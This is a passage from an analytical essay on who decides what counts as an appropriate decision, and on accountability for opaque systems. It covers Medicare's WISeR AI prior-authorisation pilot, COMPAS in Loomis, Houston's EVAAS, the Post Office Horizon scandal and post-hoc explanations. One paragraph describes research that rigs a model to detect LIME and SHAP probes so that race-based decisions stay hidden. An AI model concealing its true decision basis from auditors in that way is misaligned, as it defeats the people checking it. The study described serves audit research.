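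The organisations that wrote the criteria also had something to gain. The American College of Radiology represents doctors who earn their living from scans, and its criteria form a module in CareSelect Imaging, one of the programs that CMS had approved. The College told its members that the software would cost them far less than the payment cuts and refusals they could expect from Medicare and private insurers if the programme failed. These interests are a reason to want someone other than radiologists to check the criteria, as the law did by requiring published evidence, but they don't make the criteria wrong.

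The programme never reached its penalty stage. CMS missed several of the law's deadlines, which ran from 2015 to 2017, then ran a voluntary period from July 2018 and a test period without penalties from January 2020. It paused the programme and rescinded its rules from 1 January 2024 because the law required it to check each bill for proof of consultation in real time, which Medicare's payment system could not do reliably. In its final rule, as quoted by the American College of Radiology, CMS called this requirement an "insurmountable barrier". According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations*, CMS expected that going ahead would lead it to refuse an extraordinary number of valid claims.

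So the programme stalled without anyone establishing whether the criteria improved decisions. CMS still encourages doctors to use such software voluntarily. It cannot abandon the programme because the law still requires it, but as of March 2026 it had set no date for restarting. The American College of Radiology wants Congress to remove the real-time requirement, which CMS found unworkable but cannot change because it is written into the statute.

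### Private firms and Medicare's coverage rules

In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a six-year pilot that gives the doctor's judgement much less protection. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. These states have 6.4 million Medicare patients, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The pilot covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. One technology firm in each state uses AI to help check whether a treatment meets Medicare's coverage rules.

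A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and let the firm review the bill before Medicare pays. The firm should normally answer within three days. If it approves, Medicare will generally pay. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the firm. If the doctor goes ahead without approval and Medicare rejects the bill, the doctor or patient can appeal. Software alone may approve a request, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

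CMS emphasises that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, and the firms apply existing national and regional rules. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the firms (quoted in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). These descriptions can both be correct because someone has to interpret the rules. If a rule covers an injection only after other treatments have failed, for example, someone has to decide how many weeks of physiotherapy are enough and how much remaining pain counts as failure. Medicare's regional contractors used to review only a small percentage of claims before payment, so the treating doctor's interpretation usually stood. Under WISeR, the firm's interpretation applies instead.

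*GAO's Applicability of the Congressional Review Act (2026)* also concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

### How the firms earn their money

The regional contractors recover the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, but a WISeR firm earns money only when a refusal stands. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by taking Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that region, applying a discount and a percentage, and adjusting the result for the firm's accuracy and speed. The firm receives at most one payment per patient for each treatment. It loses the payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, and it bears the cost of handling every resubmission.

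CMS says these terms discourage wrong refusals. Whether they do depends on how often doctors fight back. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refusal earns the firm $180 if it stands, and that a successful challenge earns the firm nothing and costs it $60 in extra work. If a share *r* of doctors successfully challenge wrong refusals and the rest give up, the firm's average gain from a wrong refusal is:

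180 × (1 − *r*) − 60 × *r*

This is positive until *r* reaches 75%. A firm that cared only about money would therefore profit from wrong refusals unless at least three quarters of doctors overturned them, or the agency's audits caught enough of them. CMS audits the firms and can cut their pay or remove them for inaccurate decisions. The size of those penalties and the number of wrong refusals the audits detect matter more than whether the safeguards exist.

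Doctors have the opposite incentive. Traditional Medicare pays them for each treatment, so a doctor who gives more injections earns more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) makes this incentive central to the case for the programme. This is a fair criticism of letting doctors judge their own bills, but CMS could address it without paying reviewers for refusals. It could pay the firms a flat fee for each review and penalise both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

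### What happened in the first six months

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects as a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared the change in the six states, from 2024 and 2025 to the first half of 2026, with the change in the rest of the country. This comparison removes any part of the drop in injections that also occurred elsewhere for unrelated reasons. HealthDay (2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states and the other covered treatments by 19.5%.

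The programme probably caused most of this fall. Use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had originally planned to include but left out, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. The gap for injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three, while the gap for other treatments fell only from 21% to 18%. Some of the early injections may only have been delayed, or doctors may have learned what paperwork the firms wanted.

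Neprash said the researchers cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". To find out, researchers could have independent doctors review the records of patients who went without treatment, or compare later pain, disability and opioid use in the six states with outcomes elsewhere. They would still need a standard for how much relief makes an injection worth having.

CMS has evidence that some of the care is wasteful. In its request for applications, it cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how broadly one defines low value. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* uses the higher figure and describes the 31 services behind it as more likely to harm patients than help them. CMS also cites an earlier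 programme that required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides. An evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths. That is good evidence about ambulance rides, but an injection for back pain could matter to a patient without affecting any of those outcomes.

Critics have better evidence of delay than of lasting harm. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* reports a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where treatments that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for injections. Neither source is neutral, since Cantwell is a Democratic senator who opposes the programme and the hospitals earn money from the treatments. But CMS's own letters to the firms, which Hanson reviewed,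 describe similar problems. The agency told the New Jersey firm that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. It told the Washington firm that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters and that its pattern of refusals raised questions. The New Jersey firm took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

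Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review that linked prior authorization delays to harm in several fields, including cancer care. Many of those patients were seriously ill, and WISeR excludes emergencies and treatments that would be risky to postpone, so its delays may cause less harm.

The two sides also disagree about the clinician who must review each refusal. Paragon Health Institute, a policy group that supports WISeR, believes this review keeps people in charge of refusals. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* expect automation bias, especially if the clinicians are busy. Figures from Texas are some evidence against the idea that clinicians simply confirm the software's doubts. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports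 that the firm there approves 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, so more than half of those not approved at first succeed later. Some may have succeeded because the doctor sent missing documents. The figures do not show whether the remaining 16% deserved refusal.

In Washington, only 47% of one firm's decisions up to 30 March were approvals, according to *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* in the advocacy newsletter healthcareuncovered. The gap between the two states may reflect differences in requests, regional rules or strictness. Outsiders have trouble finding out which, since two of the firms referred a reporter's questions about their data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

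Congress has not settled the matter. In June 2026 a Republican-led House committee approved a bill that would bar federal money for WISeR, but it stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. Temporary funding keeps the programme running until 11 December. TechTarget describes internal documents that include plans to add more services.

### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

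Doctors can at least learn from Medicare's rules what the payer expects of them. Boeing based the safety of its 737 MAX airliner partly on a standard that pilots did not know they had to meet. The aircraft had software called MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. In Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

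When Boeing assessed the danger of this kind of unwanted movement, it assumed that pilots would recognise it, counter it with the controls and, if necessary, follow an existing procedure for a runaway tail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, accepted such assumptions. Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS.

The NTSB examined these assumptions in safety recommendations issued in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB did not reject relying on pilots, but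 it asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts a crew might face at once, to check other airliners for the same weakness, and to work with human factors experts on methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit tools that would help crews see which failure mattered most.

Boeing's assumption was a prediction about how people behave, and Boeing could have tested it properly. An investigator who took it as the standard would nevertheless have to say that both crews made errors. Boeing knew the most about the aircraft, had a commercial interest in an assumption that kept the design simple, and supplied much of the evidence the regulator relied on. The pilots could not challenge the standard because nobody had shown it to them.

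Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase echoes the offence of careless driving, which compares a driver with a competent and careful one. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Parliament chose the standard openly and left the details to ministers, who must consult manufacturers, road users and safety groups. Someone must still decide, for example, whether a car meets the standard if it has fewer crashes overall but hits more cyclists.

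### Experts, voters or patients?

The case for expert authority is that experts are more likely to be right about the facts. Later trials confirmed the ratings of the 1984 panel on carotid surgery, for example. But doctors who perform a procedure rate it higher than other doctors do, so expertise and self-interest are hard to separate. The philosopher David Estlund raises a deeper objection, arguing that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge. A cardiologist can estimate the chance that an operation will relieve a patient's pain, but has no special knowledge of how much pain justifies an 8% risk of death.

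Elected bodies have a better claim to decide how to spend public money and how much risk to impose on strangers, because voters can remove their members. But these bodies are poor at detail, as the imaging law showed, and they can overrule experts for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged the benefit at that age small compared with the harm from false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. It left the choice to each woman and her doctor. Radiology and cancer organisations objected, and in 2010 Congress told insurers to disregard the advice when deciding which mammograms to cover.

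Much of the dispute was about how many false alarms were acceptable to save one life, which the trials could not settle, so this was not simply a case of politics defeating science. Congress had a reasonable claim to decide what insurance should cover, but not whether mammograms saved lives. In 2024 the task force itself lowered the recommended starting age to 40, after breast cancer had become more common among younger women.

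Patients have the strongest claim to say which decisions are appropriate when the consequences fall mainly on them. The UK Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Montgomery* (2015). A doctor had not told a pregnant woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders might become stuck during birth, partly because the doctor thought the woman would then ask for a caesarean. The court ruled that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if most doctors would not mention them.

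Patient authority has limits. A competent adult's right to refuse an operation does not entitle them to one that somebody else has to fund. A patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold adds to drug resistance, which harms other people. In aviation and on the roads, the people at risk cannot each set their own standard. Passengers on the same aircraft need the same rule, and a pedestrian never agreed to share the street with an automated car.

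### What should happen when they disagree?

One sensible approach is to divide the question so that experts estimate what will happen under each option, patients decide which risks to accept for themselves, and elected bodies decide what the public will pay for and how much danger people may impose on others. For a back injection, a panel would estimate the chance and length of relief, the patient would decide whether that was worth the needle and its risks, and Medicare would decide whether the relief justified the price. Vickers and colleagues allowed for this kind of division by letting each patient have a different threshold for a biopsy.

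The division is imperfect, because experts who choose which outcomes to study have already judged what matters, as have developers who choose a proxy label. Involving patients before the study begins would reduce this problem, though patients also disagree with one another.

Keeping the questions apart would at least make refusals more honest. The RAND/UCLA panels had to ignore cost, but a payer has to consider it. If Medicare refuses an injection because the benefit is too small for the price, it should say so rather than call the treatment medically unnecessary. The doctor can then respond with arguments about money. Software could help by showing each judgement separately instead of a single red or green light, which hides who objected. For example, it could show that the specialists' panel was divided, that the insurer will not pay, and that the patient wants the treatment.

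Agreement will often be impossible, so the procedure also matters. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed four conditions under which people could accept an insurer's limits as fair even when they disagreed with them. The insurer must publish its reasons, fair-minded people must consider those reasons relevant, there must be a way to challenge and revise decisions, and someone must enforce the other three conditions. WISeR formally meets some of these. Its coverage rules are public, doctors can appeal, and CMS audits the firms. But a blank decision letter gives no reasons, and a patient could not accept a firm's share of the savings as a reason for a refusal.

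Daniels and Sabin's conditions do not cover what happens while a dispute continues, and for many patients that matters most. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington State, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. The state's WISeR firm refused it on 4 March 2026 and approved it on 30 March, according to Cantwell. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. The imaging programme would have let the doctor go ahead during the dispute. Under WISeR the doctor could have done so only by risking an unpaid bill, so in practice the patient waited.

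Which side should bear the burden of a dispute depends on which mistake is easier to undo. Medicare can recover a few hundred dollars paid for an unjustified injection, but it can't undo a month of pain for a patient who was wrongly denied one. For a permanent implant with a serious risk of infection, waiting for a second opinion is more reasonable. When a mistake could kill people who had no say in the decision, the burden should fall on whoever wants to proceed. In March 2019 the FAA followed other countries' regulators in grounding the 737 MAX, long before investigators finished their work.

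## Who is accountable when the system's reasoning cannot be inspected?

Michael Edgerly's doctor could at least resubmit the request for an injection. A refusal is much harder to challenge if nobody knows, or will say, how the software contributed to it. Accountability means somebody has to justify a decision to the people it affects and correct it if it was wrong. That requires a record of what the system received and produced, a reason the affected person can check, someone who must answer for the decision, and a remedy.

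### Three sources of opacity

Under trade secrecy, the manufacturer knows how a system works but won't disclose it, usually to keep competitors from copying the system. A judge can end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

Even if the complete program is disclosed, an expert may be unable to explain a particular result from a modern neural network, because the network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on algorithms in criminal justice, points out that a defendant who lacks that expertise has even less chance of explaining the result.

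An organisation may not know which version of its own system produced a result, who set the threshold, or what staff did with the output. Two of the WISeR firms, for example, referred questions about their data to CMS, which leaves outsiders unsure who could answer them. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes a similar risk for British prosecutors who use AI to search millions of files for evidence that might help the defence. Somebody else chose the training data and the ranking method, and the prosecutors may not understand those choices.

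Each source of opacity calls for different measures:

| | Trade secrecy | Complexity | An organisation that does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The manufacturer gives the program and data to a court or an independent expert in confidence | The organisation keeps the inputs, output and software version so that an expert can rerun the case | The organisation lists its systems and logs what staff did with each output |
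| Reason | The facts that counted and how much each one counted | How often the system is right in similar cases, and which changes to the facts would alter the result | A written policy on what the output is for |
| Who must answer | The organisation that chose to rely on a secret product | Whoever approved the system for this use | A named official with the power to stop using it |
| Remedy | Cancel the decision if the manufacturer will not disclose enough to check it | A new decision by someone who does not rely on the output | Suspend the system until somebody can explain its use |

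### A secret risk score in a Wisconsin court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS relies on a 137-question form, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016), and its manufacturer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool turned the answers into a score.

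Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also objected that the tool based its assessment on what groups of similar people had done, and that it used his sex as a factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the justices reasoned that the score came from Loomis's own answers and his public criminal record, so he could see and correct those facts and argue that the score was wrong about him. They also relied on the score's limited role, since the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence and later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

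According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the justices allowed judges to consider the tool's score when deciding whether an offender could safely avoid prison or what conditions to set for supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that someone is too dangerous for supervision outside prison has usually decided to imprison them.

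Reports that contain the score must also include written warnings that the calculation is secret, that nobody had completed a study of the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. These warnings give judges a reason to be careful but no guidance on how far to discount the score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the result but wanted judges who consider a COMPAS score to explain on the record how they reasoned about it. She also complained that the justices had not understood COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked the lawyers for both sides how it worked and got few answers, and a majority had refused to let Northpointe, its developer, submit a brief.

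### Secret performance scores for teachers

Houston's school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher's pupils had improved in standardised tests compared with other pupils in Texas. Courthouse News reports that the district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The software company SAS treated the method as a trade secret and would not share it even with the district.

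When the teachers' union sued, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure (*Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, 2017). Under earlier rulings, a public school teacher who faced being fired was entitled to hear the reason in enough detail to show any error. The teachers received their scores and some general information, but neither they nor their expert, who had limited access to the program, could recalculate the scores, and the district did not check them.

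Smith listed ways a score could be wrong, from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. The district had admitted that mistakes happened and that it would not promptly correct them, so a teacher who proved that her score was wrong could still have to keep it. Each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' pupils, so correcting one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

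The judge rejected the teachers' broader argument that using the scores was irrational. The constitution requires only that a policy have some reasonable connection to a legitimate aim, and even a crude measure of teaching can meet that test. He also did not order SAS to publish its method. He reasoned that if a public body makes important decisions with a secret formula that prevents a fair challenge, a court should strike down the policy rather than force disclosure of the formula. The case never reached trial. In the settlement, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the teachers' union AFT.

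The rulings are legally compatible, because Loomis had a full hearing before a judge who could weigh other evidence, while Houston's teachers could lose their jobs largely because of a score. But they rest on different ideas of what it takes to check a calculation. In an invented example, a risk tool adds 2 points for each previous conviction and 1 point for being unemployed, and 7 points means high risk. An unemployed man with two convictions should score 5. If a programmer mistakenly enters 4 points per conviction, he scores 9 and is rated high risk, even though every answer on his form is correct. Checking those answers, the opportunity that satisfied the Wisconsin justices, would not help him find the error. Smith's reasoning covers this kind of error, so it seems the better guide when a score strongly influences a decision.

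### When courts presume that the computer is right

Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches, because its accounting software showed money missing. The software, Fujitsu's Horizon, had faults that created false shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting, according to the Law Gazette. A public inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result (The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*).

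A change in the rules of evidence made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer records from criminal trials unless the prosecution showed that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997 because it thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people had entered, and that the rule could defeat sound prosecutions on a technicality. After the repeal, courts returned to an older presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

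A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but a subpostmaster saw only her own branch's screen and receipts, while the error logs that could have helped her belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that senior managers ought to have realised the software was unreliable, yet kept prosecuting people as if its figures could not be wrong.

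Another problem with the presumption is that a computer can be reliable in general but unreliable in the cases that reach court. If 12,000 branches balanced their accounts every month and the software wrongly showed a shortfall once in 10,000 times, it would be right 99.99% of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 20 subpostmasters a year also stole, prosecutors would see about 34 shortfalls, and 14 of them (41%) would be the software's fault. These figures are invented, but the effect is general, because investigators look only at accounts that seem wrong, and software errors are far more common among those than among accounts as a whole.

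Narinder Aujla ran a branch in Dudley that used Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software. He began to see discrepancies about a year after it was installed and made up the smaller ones with his own money. The helpline told him to carry the larger ones over to the next week, and each time the total grew. A court convicted him of theft in 1998 over a £10,000 loss, and he spent four months in prison. The Criminal Cases Review Commission has sent his case to the Court of Appeal (*Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC*). His trial took place while section 69 was still in force, so restoring the old rule would not by itself prevent such convictions. Someone also has to look for faults in the software. A consultant working for another subpostmaster's solicitors had identified several in 1997.

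Parliament has since overturned hundreds of Horizon convictions, but the presumption that computer evidence is reliable still stands. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish it. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that her amendment would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all require more proof of reliability and that their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of procedure.

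Those rules come from the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), which record worries about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The concern is reasonable because phone records and breath tests appear in many trials, but Chakrabarti's amendment largely met it by exempting evidence that nobody disputes. The committee approved narrower changes, about computer output that depends on what people typed in, and sent them to ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect in October but did not change the hearsay rules, where such a change would belong.

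In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could show that a system had failed without proper access to it (Parallel Parliament). A new rule would still leave this problem unsolved. A right to challenge computer evidence would have done little for the subpostmasters unless the Post Office also had to hand over its error logs.

### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, blame can fall on the nearest person, even if they had little control over it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

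One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Much of the public discussion concerned his mistake. Elish emphasised that automation had left pilots with little practice at handling such a situation, the danger Bainbridge had described in 1983.

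An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving. The NTSB found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

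Vasquez was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road and she could probably have prevented the death by doing it. Elish's idea is most useful here for showing that Uber escaped blame, although it had given one person the tedious task of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene. How much blame an operator deserves depends on whether they had the information, time, training and authority to change the result. Vasquez had most of these, but the subpostmasters, who could not see inside Horizon, had almost none, and their contracts and the courts still held them responsible for its errors.

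People seem inclined to blame the human. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which participants read about crashes where a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than when only the machine had made one. Their blame of the human driver did not fall in the same way.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

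A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the injury. In 2019 the lawyers Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen reasoned that, under this rule, a doctor who gives standard treatment will usually be safe from liability even if AI software correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from standard treatment on the software's advice and harms the patient could be liable. If they are right, the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients lose much of its potential benefit.

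Jurors may judge a doctor partly by whether the doctor followed the software's advice. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient came to harm. The software recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable when the doctor gave standard care, and also when the doctor followed the software. A doctor advised to give standard care was therefore better off accepting. When the software recommended unusual care, the doctor could not both follow it and give standard care, so rejecting the advice did not offer the same protection.

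Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a more common situation in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. About 1,300 adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about AI varied. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
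|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

Rejecting correct advice made the radiologist look considerably worse. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the radiologist did not look significantly better than with no AI. A radiologist who uses such software therefore takes on a legal risk without much protection, and can reduce that risk by ordering more tests whenever the software flags something. Patients would then have more false alarms, which a malpractice jury never sees.

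Telling participants about the software's error rates changed their verdicts, mainly in the brain bleed case. When they learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms, the share siding against the radiologist who had dismissed one fell from 73% to 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and they learned that it missed something in only 1% of the scans it cleared, the share fell from 50% to 34%. The false-alarm figure is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because a scan with a warning still has about an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, which is a good reason to examine it a second time.

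The participants in both studies read short summaries alone, online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, so hindsight bias could have raised blame in every version, but it is less likely to explain the differences between versions.

### Interpretable models or tested accuracy?

Perhaps organisations should avoid opaque systems altogether. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These models are simple enough for a person to follow from the facts to the result. She argued that they are usually no less accurate when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age and previous convictions, although many people assume otherwise.

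Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS that fits in a few lines. It predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

The rules predict arrest for defendants who meet certain conditions based on age, sex and number of offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could check them in a minute and would notice at once if the court had the wrong number of offences. A legislator could object to the use of sex or age. Neither person could do this with a secret score based on 137 questions.

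The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years without knowing how it relieved pain, but trials had shown that it worked. Many treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be useless or harmful. London argued that careful tests of a system's accuracy in its intended use serve patients better than an account of how it works. The Swedish breast screening trial fits his argument, because its results did not depend on anyone knowing why the software marked a particular shadow.

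A model can pass a test of accuracy and still be dangerous to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but one of the interpretable models contained a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained in 2015 that the pattern was real because doctors, knowing that asthma made pneumonia dangerous, sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the prediction and sent them home could have killed them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and testing it against recorded deaths would only have confirmed its accuracy.

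That case shows that accuracy on past records is not enough. It does not refute London's argument, because a randomised trial of sending patients home on the model's advice could have revealed the danger, though some of the patients would have been harmed. Interpretability also has limits. The Public Safety Assessment is completely open, but it did not significantly improve decisions in the Wisconsin trial. In experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to read.

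Accountability depends largely on whether anyone can find out later if the system was right. A hospital can check screening software against biopsy results, and keep checking as the software and the patients change. Houston's school district used EVAAS itself as the measure of good teaching and had no independent answer to compare it with. In cases like that, the only protection is a reason that people can examine. An accused person also has a claim to a reason even if the system has a good record, because they cannot tell from a 95% success rate whether their case is among the other 5%.

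### Explanations produced afterwards

Many companies try to keep the complex model and add a second program to explain it. This program examines the model's output and reports which facts seemed to matter most. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the person reading it cannot tell which.

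For images, explanation programs often highlight the areas that influenced the result, but they don't show why those areas led to it. Rudin shows a picture of a husky in which the highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" look almost the same as those for "transverse flute". In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers inside trained image models with random ones, which erased what the models had learned. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same areas, so their highlights could not have explained the models' reasoning.

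Explanations of a system's decisions can also hide the real reasons for them. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to deceive LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that repeatedly make small changes to a person's details and measure how the output changes. Many of the altered records look unlike any real person's. The researchers built a program that judged real defendants by race alone but detected the artificial records and judged those by a harmless factor. The tools then often reported the harmless factor as the main reason. A company could use the same method to hide how its system makes decisions. A language model's visible reasoning is also an incomplete record of how it reached its answer.

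People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice, and many described features that only the wrong face had. Courts still require judges to give reasons, because an appeal court can check whether the stated reasons justify the sentence, whatever the judge was really thinking. Abrahamson's proposal for COMPAS relied on this kind of check, which works when a judge has taken responsibility for the reasons and can be overruled on them. Nobody is accountable for an explanation that a program attaches to a score unless an official adopts it and has to defend it.

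### What a European company must explain

A 2025 European ruling comes closer to requiring an account of what the system actually did. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union). European data protection law entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough.

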